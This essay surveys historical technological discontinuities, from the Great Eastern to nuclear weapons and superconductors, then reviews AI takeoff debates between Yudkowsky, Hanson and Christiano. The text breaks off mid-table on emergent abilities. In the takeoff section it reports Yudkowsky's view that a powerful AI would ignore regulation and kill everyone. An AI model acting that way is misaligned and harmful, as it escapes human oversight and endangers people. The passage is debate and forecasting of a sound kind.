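In 1852 the navy's record holder was the *Duke of Wellington*, at 3,759 tons, about a sixth of the *Great Eastern*'s size. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend, which implies that ships had been growing by a little over 0.4% a year, or doubling about every 160 years. Measured by weight instead of capacity, the ship was 407 years ahead.

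But the growth of naval ships had been speeding up. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a fairly straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869. This corresponds to the hyperbola

$$T = \left(\frac{k}{1869 - t}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $T$ is the tonnage in year $t$ and $k$ is a constant. Tonnage doubles whenever the time left before 1869 shrinks to an eighth. If the curve passes through the *Duke of Wellington*, it gives a largest ship of about 4,300 tons in 1858. It reaches 22,990 tons only in the last weeks before 1869, which is why the ship's lead shrinks to about 11 years on this trend.

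The drop from 416 years to 11 does not show that the *Great Eastern* was an ordinary part of an accelerating trend. On this curve, a ship launched in 1858 could not be more than 11 years early, whatever its size, because the curve reaches every size by 1869. The hyperbola does fit the earlier naval record well, which is evidence that ship size had been accelerating for a long time.

The hyperbola also failed soon afterwards. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901. Grace treats this as a small example of what happens when a trend heads for infinity in the real world. Iron had removed one limit on length. The navy's longest wooden warships, at 335 feet, were too weak for their length, while the iron *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long. Demand was another limit. Too few people wanted to travel to Australia, so the owners put the ship on the Atlantic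 route, where its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 they expected. The ship later laid the 1866 telegraph cable, another of the ten large jumps.

The forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere examined the same ship separately in *Discontinuous Progress*. He compared its length with that of earlier ships and estimated a discontinuity of about 40 years. Measuring length instead of capacity does not explain why this is so far below 400 years, because under exponential growth length would also increase more slowly. His figure is close to the 41 years that other ships took to catch up in length. The figure of about 400 years is how long catching up would have taken at the old rate of growth.

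### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Several inventions that people usually call revolutionary did not produce a robust discontinuity. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American companies were mass-producing it by 1944. AI Impacts looked at syphilis because penicillin quickly became the preferred treatment for it. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, or in cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell steeply, but the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin was widely used.

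One possible reason, according to Grace, is that an earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well for patients who took it. It was very unpleasant to take, so penicillin's main advantage may have been that more patients would accept treatment. Treatments had also been improving quickly for some time, since doctors had recently been using mercury and even infecting patients with malaria. The study did not cover pneumonia or infected wounds, so penicillin may have had a sudden effect on those.

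The data on Eli Whitney's cotton gin has a different problem, which is that some of it is missing. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* finds that two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of over a thousand years each, compared with 10 to 25 years for Whitney's. They may look like such large jumps only because nobody recorded the machines in between. Grace adds that American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin, and that people kept using other methods for at least sixty years after it.

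The figures for book production contain five discontinuities, and the last two come after the printing press. But those two were not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and the figures are so far apart in time that even a slightly irregular trend will sometimes produce one a century ahead of expectation. The price of books in England fell sharply after the press arrived, but it had also fallen sharply not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment. The press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production.

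An invention can therefore change the world without producing a robust discontinuity in the obvious measures. One 400-year discontinuity came from a ship that lost money, though some famous inventions, such as nuclear weapons, also produced large ones.

### Where jumps were more common

The largest difference was between trends in what the group called product features and all other trends. A product feature is a desirable quality of a usable object that isn't the object's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 product feature trends had 73 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends had 15, an average of 0.7.

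One explanation is that few people try to maximize a single feature. Most shipowners want profitable ships, so the record for size may lie well below what engineers could build until someone like Brunel decides to go further. When many people compete to improve the same thing, they are more likely to have taken the intermediate steps already. Grace raised this as a question and did not test it. Features are also easier to measure than overall value, so the team may have had a better chance of finding jumps in them. The team had only three measures of overall value, all with poor data, and found no discontinuities in those.

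The averages also count related trends separately. Four of the 16 features measure the height of buildings or other structures, so one tall tower can add to several of them at once. The contrast between features and other measures is probably real, but these 16 trends provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

The trends without a robust discontinuity included telecommunications bandwidth, computer chess, image recognition and particle accelerators. The accelerator result agrees with the roughly exponential curve on the Livingston chart.

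On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. Such jumps were rare, at roughly one per trend every thousand years, but each was large. The remaining 86% includes smaller jumps and jumps that weren't robust, so not all of it was smooth.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity also had a sharp change, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity. If the connection is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

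However, part of this connection follows from the method. When a trend suddenly steepens, the next record will almost certainly be ahead of the old trend line, and the team started a new trend only at the third fast point. Grace described the result as a quick observation that needed checking.

Fast growth after a jump can also be short-lived. According to the figures Grace used, the record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

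Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, but this could be because older records are so incomplete. They did not become more common over the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Of the nine events since 1900 with a robust discontinuity of any size, seven had happened by 1960.

This pattern may come from measuring jumps in years. A technology whose performance doubles every two years improves about a million billion times in a century, so a new device would have to be that much better than the last to be a hundred years early. For a measure that grows by 1% a year, an improvement of 2.7 times is enough. The fastest-moving technologies can therefore almost never have a large discontinuity on this definition, even when they change more in a single year than they did in an earlier century.

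### How reliable the count is

The researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share of the 38 with a large robust discontinuity, 32%, is probably higher than it would be for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. The bound isn't strict because the team studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times.

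Much of the data comes from Wikipedia, and the team did not check all of it. Grace had corrected so many errors that she expected more to remain. She still thought the general picture was right and said she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three.

The bridge results depended heavily on judgement. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports eight discontinuities, the largest being 2,230 years for a Tibetan bridge from 1430. The record follows neither a straight line nor an exponential curve, so the team treated it as a series of straight lines. When it tried different lines, the sizes of the discontinuities changed, and only five bridges stayed on the list every time. Of these, Grace accepted only the George Washington Bridge as a clear break from the earlier trend, though another researcher could reasonably have accepted more, or none.

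### Sempere's fifty technologies

In 2020, Sempere tried to avoid a biased choice of cases by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the fifty.

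To compare this with the AI Impacts figure of 32%, he guessed that closer study would find that a third of the 12 were large and robust. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

He also estimated how long a technology takes to jump. Excluding printing, the first big discontinuity came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. That implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point. Multiplying this by the 10% of technologies that ever jump gives 0.1% a year for an arbitrary technology.

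The AI Impacts figure is also about 0.1% a year, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Sempere's number depends on his guess of one third and on starting in 1750. When he counted from the first mention of each technology instead, the average wait was 1,055 years, mainly because technologies such as printing have long histories.

Sempere's method avoids one bias but relies more on one person's opinion, and he admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. For example, in *Added techprior database* (2020), he rated the jump in aviation as big because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than their predecessors. This rating is based on a judgement about the inventors, not on a measured trend. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, in 1956, when a British jet was 19 years ahead of the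 previous trend. The two results are compatible because a series that begins with the Wrights' first powered flights cannot show whether those flights were a jump.

A member of the AI Impacts team checked the overlap between the two studies and found that the team had investigated eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. The team had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. That share is somewhat higher than the third Sempere had guessed, but eight cases are too few to settle whether his guess was right.

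The same researcher also objected that some of the fifty are whole fields, such as robotics, while others are single products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump, and the rate for one specific technology should be lower. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found that big discontinuities were equally common in both, at 24%. Medium ones were more common in the broad group, at 29% against 10%.

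A list of well-known technologies also has a bias similar to the one in Krauss's lists of discoveries. Wikipedia's editors may have included some technologies because they advanced suddenly, and the list omits forgotten technologies that improved slowly or failed. Sempere acknowledged that the editors may have favoured whatever came to mind most easily.

He nevertheless used the result as a starting point for AI, and raised his estimate of the chance of a large and robust discontinuity to about 30%. He said he had not reached this number in a principled way, and that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research.

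## Why an advance looks sudden from outside and gradual from inside

Counts like Sempere's show how often technologies leapt ahead of their trends, but not why or who expected it. Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, looked for patterns in the cases AI Impacts had collected. One is that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

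Progress then often speeds up. The intensity of the brightest artificial lights doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the first laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years, which is some thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. People in a field see the poor first version and the work that led to it, but most other people hear of a technology only once it is useful and improving quickly.

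Korzekwa also found that famous advances often follow lesser-known ones. Before the laser, for example, engineers had developed electrical discharge lamps and a very bright flash that used explosives and argon. He presents these patterns as impressions and gives about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his cases were candidates for the AI Impacts list of jumps, so he was less likely to find technologies that improved gradually without a recognisable first version.

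### Flight across the Atlantic

Some jumps happen because progress on one measure doesn't count until a technology passes a threshold on another. An aircraft can't hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until it can fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, but its longest flight covered 852 feet. By 1913 the speed record for aircraft was 127 miles per hour and the longest flight was over 630 miles. Aircraft were about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners, but the liners still held the Atlantic record.

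In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 122 miles per hour was slightly below the 1913 aircraft speed record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* nevertheless puts their flight 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, because all the speed that aircraft had gained since 1903 entered the Atlantic record on one day. Grace estimates that the Wrights' aircraft would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have flown that far in 1903.

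Levinthal (1998) argues in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* that the critical event in a sudden change is often applying an existing technology to a new use, which he compares to the origin of a species. The bomber fits this description. Its designers had meant it to reach German cities, and it mainly needed to carry fuel instead of bombs to reach Ireland.

### The first intercontinental missile

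A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. If one ignores the air and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, needs a horizontal speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $R$ is the range. For 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance that Alcock and Brown flew, the speed is about 3.8 kilometres per second, or 7,500 knots. A Lockheed Constellation airliner had set an Atlantic record of 288 knots in 1945. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean at all would therefore be many times faster than the aircraft of its day.

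The Soviet R-7 first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, probably at around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts it about 500 years ahead of the trend. Its exact speed is uncertain, but it would have been less than a hundred years ahead only if it flew at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

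As Grace points out, anyone who followed both rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump. The German V-2 had a range of about 320 kilometres in 1944, and the Soviet R-5 reached 1,200 kilometres in 1953. Range had doubled about every five years, and at that pace a rocket would reach 3,000 kilometres by about 1959. The R-7 flew about twice that distance in 1957, so it was also ahead of the rocket trend, but by years rather than centuries.

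### Nuclear explosives

Over about a thousand years, the most powerful explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The atomic bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump in explosive power to a natural gap between the energy densities of chemical and nuclear sources. A kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on her list, holds 142. The next source up is tritium, the poorest nuclear source, which holds over 580,000 megajoules per kilogram, while uranium holds about 80 million.

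Even a very inefficient nuclear bomb could set a record. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. The same weight of uranium would have released nearly 4,000 times as much energy if every atom had split.

Grace also argued that feeble nuclear weapons were impossible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. A commenter on her essay objected that weak ones exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which could explode with the force of only ten tons of TNT. But its projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was still nearly 300 times as powerful as TNT by weight. If Fat Man had partly failed and produced the force of only 500 tonnes of TNT, it would still have been about 100 times as powerful by weight. The energy gap between nuclear and chemical explosives seems to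 explain the jump better than the critical mass does.

Physicists approached the bomb in steps. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one. After Hahn and Strassmann's 1938 experiment, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about four when a carbon atom burns. By April 1939, groups in Paris and New York had found that fission also releases more than one neutron, so a chain reaction might be possible. Niels Bohr worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and he doubted that anyone could separate enough of it.

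In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but their underestimate made a bomb look practical. They also estimated that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

Enrico Fermi's group worked on a controlled chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. They tracked a number $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If $k$ is below 1, a single neutron leads to a limited total:

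$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The total is about 8 when $k$ is 0.87, and 100 when $k$ is 0.99. Once $k$ reaches 1, there is no limit. In 1941 the group estimated that even an infinitely large pile of their first design would have a $k$ of only about 0.87. With purer materials and better designs, the estimate passed 1 in the summer of 1942, and a working pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction that December. The physicists had watched $k$ rise by a few hundredths at a time, while an observer who measured only the power output would have seen almost nothing until the end.

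### Cryo-electron microscopy

A new instrument can also improve for decades before it suddenly becomes useful to outsiders. Cryo-electron microscopy shows the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. An electron beam quickly damages these molecules, so researchers freeze them in a thin layer of glassy ice and use a weak beam. The weak beam makes each image extremely noisy, so a computer has to combine thousands of images of identical molecules to produce a clear one. Joachim Frank began working on ways to combine images in the 1970s, and Jacques Dubochet's group developed the freezing method in the early 1980s.

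Images of the ribosome, the structure in cells that makes proteins, provide a rough record of progress. The best images had a resolution of about 25 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre, so smaller is better) in 1995, 11.5 in 2000 and 5.5 in 2010. The smallest visible detail was halving in size about every seven years. At that rate, the resolution would have reached about 3.7 ångströms by 2014.

New cameras that engineers had been developing for about a decade reached laboratories in 2012 and 2013. Older digital cameras turned electrons into light before recording them, which blurred the image. The new ones detected the electrons directly and took many frames a second, so software could correct for the sample's movement under the beam. In 2014 researchers published an image of most of a ribosome at 3.2 ångströms, only about a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend.

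The jump was larger for smaller molecules. In 2008, researchers published an image of TRPV1, a protein that senses heat and the burning ingredient in chilli peppers, at a resolution of 19 ångströms. Another group reached 3.4 ångströms in 2013. At the rate ribosome images improved, this would have taken about 17 years instead of five, so it counts as a discontinuity of about 12 years.

As the resolution of electron microscopy improves from about 5 to 3.5 ångströms, researchers begin to see the side chains of a protein and can work out where most of its atoms are. Before the field reached that resolution, critics had nicknamed it "blobology". Researchers used electron microscopy to add roughly a hundred structures a year to the Protein Data Bank in the early 2010s, and more than 2,000 in 2020. A biologist who only wanted to know the structure of a protein would have noticed little before 2013,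 but specialists had seen groups reach 3.3 ångströms with photographic film in 2010, for viruses whose symmetry gives each image many copies of the same part.

### Secrecy and late adoption

Outsiders may also miss gradual progress because somebody hides it. In 1940, physicists in Britain and the United States largely stopped publishing their work on fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals in 1942, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Most people had no such clue and first learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

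A technology can also be public for years before most people have reason to notice it. Apart from airships and a few flying boats, regular commercial flights across the Atlantic began after the Second World War. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833* reports that the first piston-engined services took 16 or 17 hours, about as long as Alcock and Brown's flight in 1919. Jets cut this to seven hours in 1958, and liners became obsolete in the 1960s. The ordinary traveller's journey changed about forty years after the 1919 jump in the record for crossing the ocean.

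Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 but thought it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body. Korzekwa attributes a ten-year delay in its development largely to scepticism and disagreement about its chemistry and medical value. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain pursued it as an injection anyway. Their first purification apparatus did not produce enough to save their first patient, but within a few years the drug was saving soldiers.

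### High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors surprised the specialists too. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to about 23 in 1973. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* notes that theory at the time apparently put the limit at about 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at up to 35 kelvin in a copper-oxide ceramic, even though most ceramics do not conduct electricity. They called it only "possible" superconductivity in their paper's title, and many physicists doubted it until a group in Tokyo confirmed it late that year.

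The next steps came quickly, but each followed from the last. Paul Chu's group in Houston put the material under pressure and found signs of superconductivity above 50 kelvin. This suggested replacing the material's lanthanum with a smaller element to squeeze the crystal from within. Early in 1987, Chu's group and colleagues in Alabama used yttrium and reached about 93 kelvin.

AI Impacts puts the 1986 compound 26 years ahead of the trend and the yttrium compound 140 years ahead. But the smaller jump was probably the greater surprise, because it showed that the supposed temperature limit was wrong. By the time of the larger jump, many laboratories were searching similar materials for higher temperatures.

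The limit was also weaker than it sounded, because it depended on estimates of how strongly vibrations in a crystal can bind electrons into pairs, and the theory did not determine that strength. In 2015 physicists reported that hydrogen sulphide under enormous pressure superconducts at 203 kelvin, apparently because of the same kind of vibrations, so the specialists of the early 1980s seem to have been wrong even about the mechanism they understood best.

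The practical effects have come much more slowly. Nearly forty years after the discovery, *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7* (Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2026) describes renewed interest in copper-oxide superconductors for the next generation of magnets.

### Whether the right measure can remove any jump

Some readers of Korzekwa's study objected that anyone free to choose the measure and the period can make any advance look gradual, in which case calling an advance gradual explains nothing.

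The atomic bomb shows how much the choice of measure matters. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the cost of explosive power in 2014 dollars. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, while the same power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the whole project's cost. By this measure, the bomb was no advance. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

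In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) considers why cost might change more smoothly than power. If a project becomes slightly cheaper every year, people will start it as soon as it is worth the money, so it will rarely be a great bargain when it first appears. She does not think this explains the bomb, because nobody had earlier considered building one and rejected it as too expensive. She also notes that one aircraft with an atomic bomb could do the work of many aircraft with ordinary bombs, so the cost of destroying a city may have fallen suddenly even though the cost of explosive power did not.

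The critics preferred physics to trend lines. In the 1930s, a physicist could compare the measured masses of uranium and lighter atoms and calculate how much energy splitting a uranium atom would release, which no one could have predicted from the history of explosives. This is a good reason to look at physical limits as well as trends, but a physicist could not tell from the masses alone whether a chain reaction was possible or when anyone would build a bomb.

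People inside an industry can also see a jump that is hidden from economists who look only at totals for the whole economy. Field (1994) argues in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that technology's contribution to economy-wide growth is relatively stable, while single industries may change little for decades or centuries and then have a sudden breakthrough.

### What specialists expected

One way to limit the choice of measures is to ask what specialists forecast shortly before an advance. If they expected roughly the right result at roughly the right time, the advance was not sudden for them, even if it was far above the old trend. Such forecasts are also better evidence than later memories because, as Kuhn argued, scientists tend to remember past progress as smoother than it was.

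| Advance | What specialists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic flight | In 1914 an American team had a flying boat nearly ready to cross with stops | US Navy crossing with stops in May 1919, non-stop flight in June |
| Intercontinental missile | In 1954 a US Air Force committee under John von Neumann thought the US could have one by about 1960 | Soviet test in 1957, US missile in service in 1959 |
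| Atomic bomb | In 1941 a British committee expected the force of 1,800 tons of TNT and material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | About 20,000 tons in 1945 |
| Cryo-electron microscopy | In 1995 Richard Henderson calculated that about 10,000 images of a molecule could in principle show atomic detail | Near-atomic images of ribosomes from about 30,000 copies in 2013 |
| Superconductors | Before 1986, a limit of about 30 kelvin | 35 kelvin in 1986 and 93 in 1987 |

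On this test, the missile was a much smaller surprise than the superconductor of 1986, although its lead over the earlier trend was about twenty times as long. The British committee's estimate of the bomb's power was wrong by a factor of about ten, but it was much closer than anyone would have got by extending the trend in chemical explosives. Henderson calculated what was possible but gave no date, so the calculation was only a partial forecast.

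Whether an advance looks sudden depends on how long before it one asks. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The bomb would have surprised most specialists then, twelve years before Hiroshima, but eight years later a government committee was planning one. A fair comparison of technologies would have to use the same interval for all of them, such as two or five years before the advance.

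How sudden an advance looks also depends on which expert one asks, since Korzekwa found that experts often disagree until the moment it succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Before the first atomic test, some of the project's scientists bet on its power, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. But he thinks such researchers usually agreed on the outlines of the problem and mostly knew what they did not know. A single forecast can't show both the disagreement and the shared understanding, so a good test of whether an advance was sudden would need the whole range of expert opinion.

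The table also favours successes, as Krauss's lists of discoveries do, because historians remember the committee that expected a missile by 1960 better than they remember committees that expected machines nobody built.

Secrecy makes it harder to say who counts as a specialist. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, in a country house near Cambridge and recording their conversations. Heisenberg had led much of Germany's work on uranium, but when he heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe the bomb was nuclear.

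## Whether AI itself has advanced in jumps, 2008 to 2026

AI researchers have argued since 2008 about whether their field will advance in jumps, and some recorded their predictions. This makes AI easier to judge than lasers or superconductors, where historians have to reconstruct what specialists expected. Most of the argument concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

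### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which later became a book. According to the book's foreword, the main question was whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom".

Yudkowsky expected AI capability to rise fast, over weeks or hours, and locally, with a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else. He thought general intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, and that an AI built on them could start the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described.

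Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, and each technology would help them develop others. A single team could then hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world, because it would depend on thousands of improvements made by others.

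### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the case for continuous progress a more precise form. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first.
2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still transform the economy and warfare.
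3. Therefore the world will already be changing very quickly when the incredibly powerful AI arrives.

He also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

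Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online chat, where Yudkowsky mainly attacked the second step. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. For example, the first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. A reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001. He said an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

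Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, for example, and the remaining delay was mostly official approval. He therefore expected world output to follow its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules, at which point he expected it to kill everyone.

Christiano replied that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. Each doubling of the field's speed might then take half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation. Progress would become extremely fast, but people would see it speeding up. He asked why AI should contribute little to research until it could double its own ability in ten seconds. But he thought a hard (very abrupt) takeoff was very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for research and then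 suddenly began to.

Their deepest disagreement was about investment. Christiano expected companies to be spending so much on every promising approach that nobody could leap far ahead with a neglected one. Yudkowsky answered that major inventions often come from neglected approaches. The Wright brothers, for instance, built their aircraft with a tiny share of the world's spending on transport.

AI spending has since grown, which favors Christiano's view. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. This growth makes a neglected approach less likely but doesn't rule one out, because AI companies could all be spending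 on similar designs.

### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would test their views, and the best they found was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16%. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

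Yudkowsky had considered the result twice as likely as Christiano had, so if this bet were the only evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If AI had failed, the ratio would have barely changed, to 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

But the IMO gold medal provides little evidence about jumps. Christiano had warned that people had invested little in AI for proving theorems, so there was no real trend to break. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems might have missed the gold. The medal came earlier than both forecasters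 expected, but that does not show that AI's ability rose abruptly.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump in intelligence was human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our brain structures but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He concluded that a small change in design can produce a huge increase in what a mind can do.

Christiano answered that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction. Nothing pushed chimpanzees towards building machines, so the ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so they should find the intermediate steps. AI Impacts found many jumps in product features, which few designers try to maximise, and this gives the argument some support.

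Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change let brains that had evolved for chipping stone and outwitting rivals also design nuclear reactors. Such changes must therefore be possible, and AI developers might come across one too.

Fossils and stone tools suggest a slower history than "chimpanzee to human" implies. *Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago with a brain larger than a chimpanzee's but smaller than ours, and its hand-axes changed little for about a million years. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Most of the growth in technical capability came long after brains had reached their modern size, as people added to what earlier generations had learned.

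This supports Christiano's claim that intermediate minds come first, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. The ability to accumulate knowledge may have a threshold, and a small change in the brain may have started a process that took a long time to show results. Yudkowsky also pointed out that ten thousand years is an instant by evolution's standards. If AI development sped up by a similar factor, the equivalent period might last a month. Human intelligence evolved only once, so we can't tell from it how common such thresholds are.

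### Copying a brain

In *Discontinuous paths* (2014), Katja Grace argued that technology almost always improves fairly smoothly. She thought brain emulation, the scanning and copying that Allen and Greaves had considered, could be an exception because engineers would be "stealing" a finished technology instead of designing one.

She compared this to an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People's lock-picking tools improve gradually but bring them no nanotechnology until the day they open the lock and have all of it. As with the first flight across the Atlantic, steady progress on one measure produces a jump on another. Grace found it odd that many people also expected, for entirely different reasons, a jump from AI that humans design, and asked whether this was a coincidence.

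Emulation might not be very sudden, because researchers would probably copy the brains of insects and mice first, and the first human copy might run slowly on very expensive computers. Language models also draw on something that already exists, since they learn from text that people wrote over centuries. A model that has learned only a little from that text is already slightly useful, so copying need not be all-or-nothing.

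### Image recognition, chess and Go

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image recognition contest, changed the course of AI research, but AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend. The winning error rate fell 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%, and AlexNet then cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. This estimate is weak because it relies on only two earlier results, and the true trend could easily have been steeper or flatter.

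Chess has a much longer record. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is calculated from their results. A player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them. AI Impacts looked at the rating of the best program on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Programs also took about 30 years to pass through the human range. One was beating weak tournament players in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

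The change was faster in Go. The best programs of 2015 played like strong amateurs, and in March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Yudkowsky counted this as a clear break from the trend. Christiano thought it amounted to only a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer could hold the record. They could both be right, since progress may have been smooth per dollar but not per year.

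### Abilities that seem to emerge

Since about 2020, developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are missing in small models and present in large ones. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. If models improve this way, a dangerous ability could appear with little warning.

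Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. The table shows six hypothetical models, each ten percentage points more accurate per digit than the last.

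| Model | Single digits right | Whole answers right |
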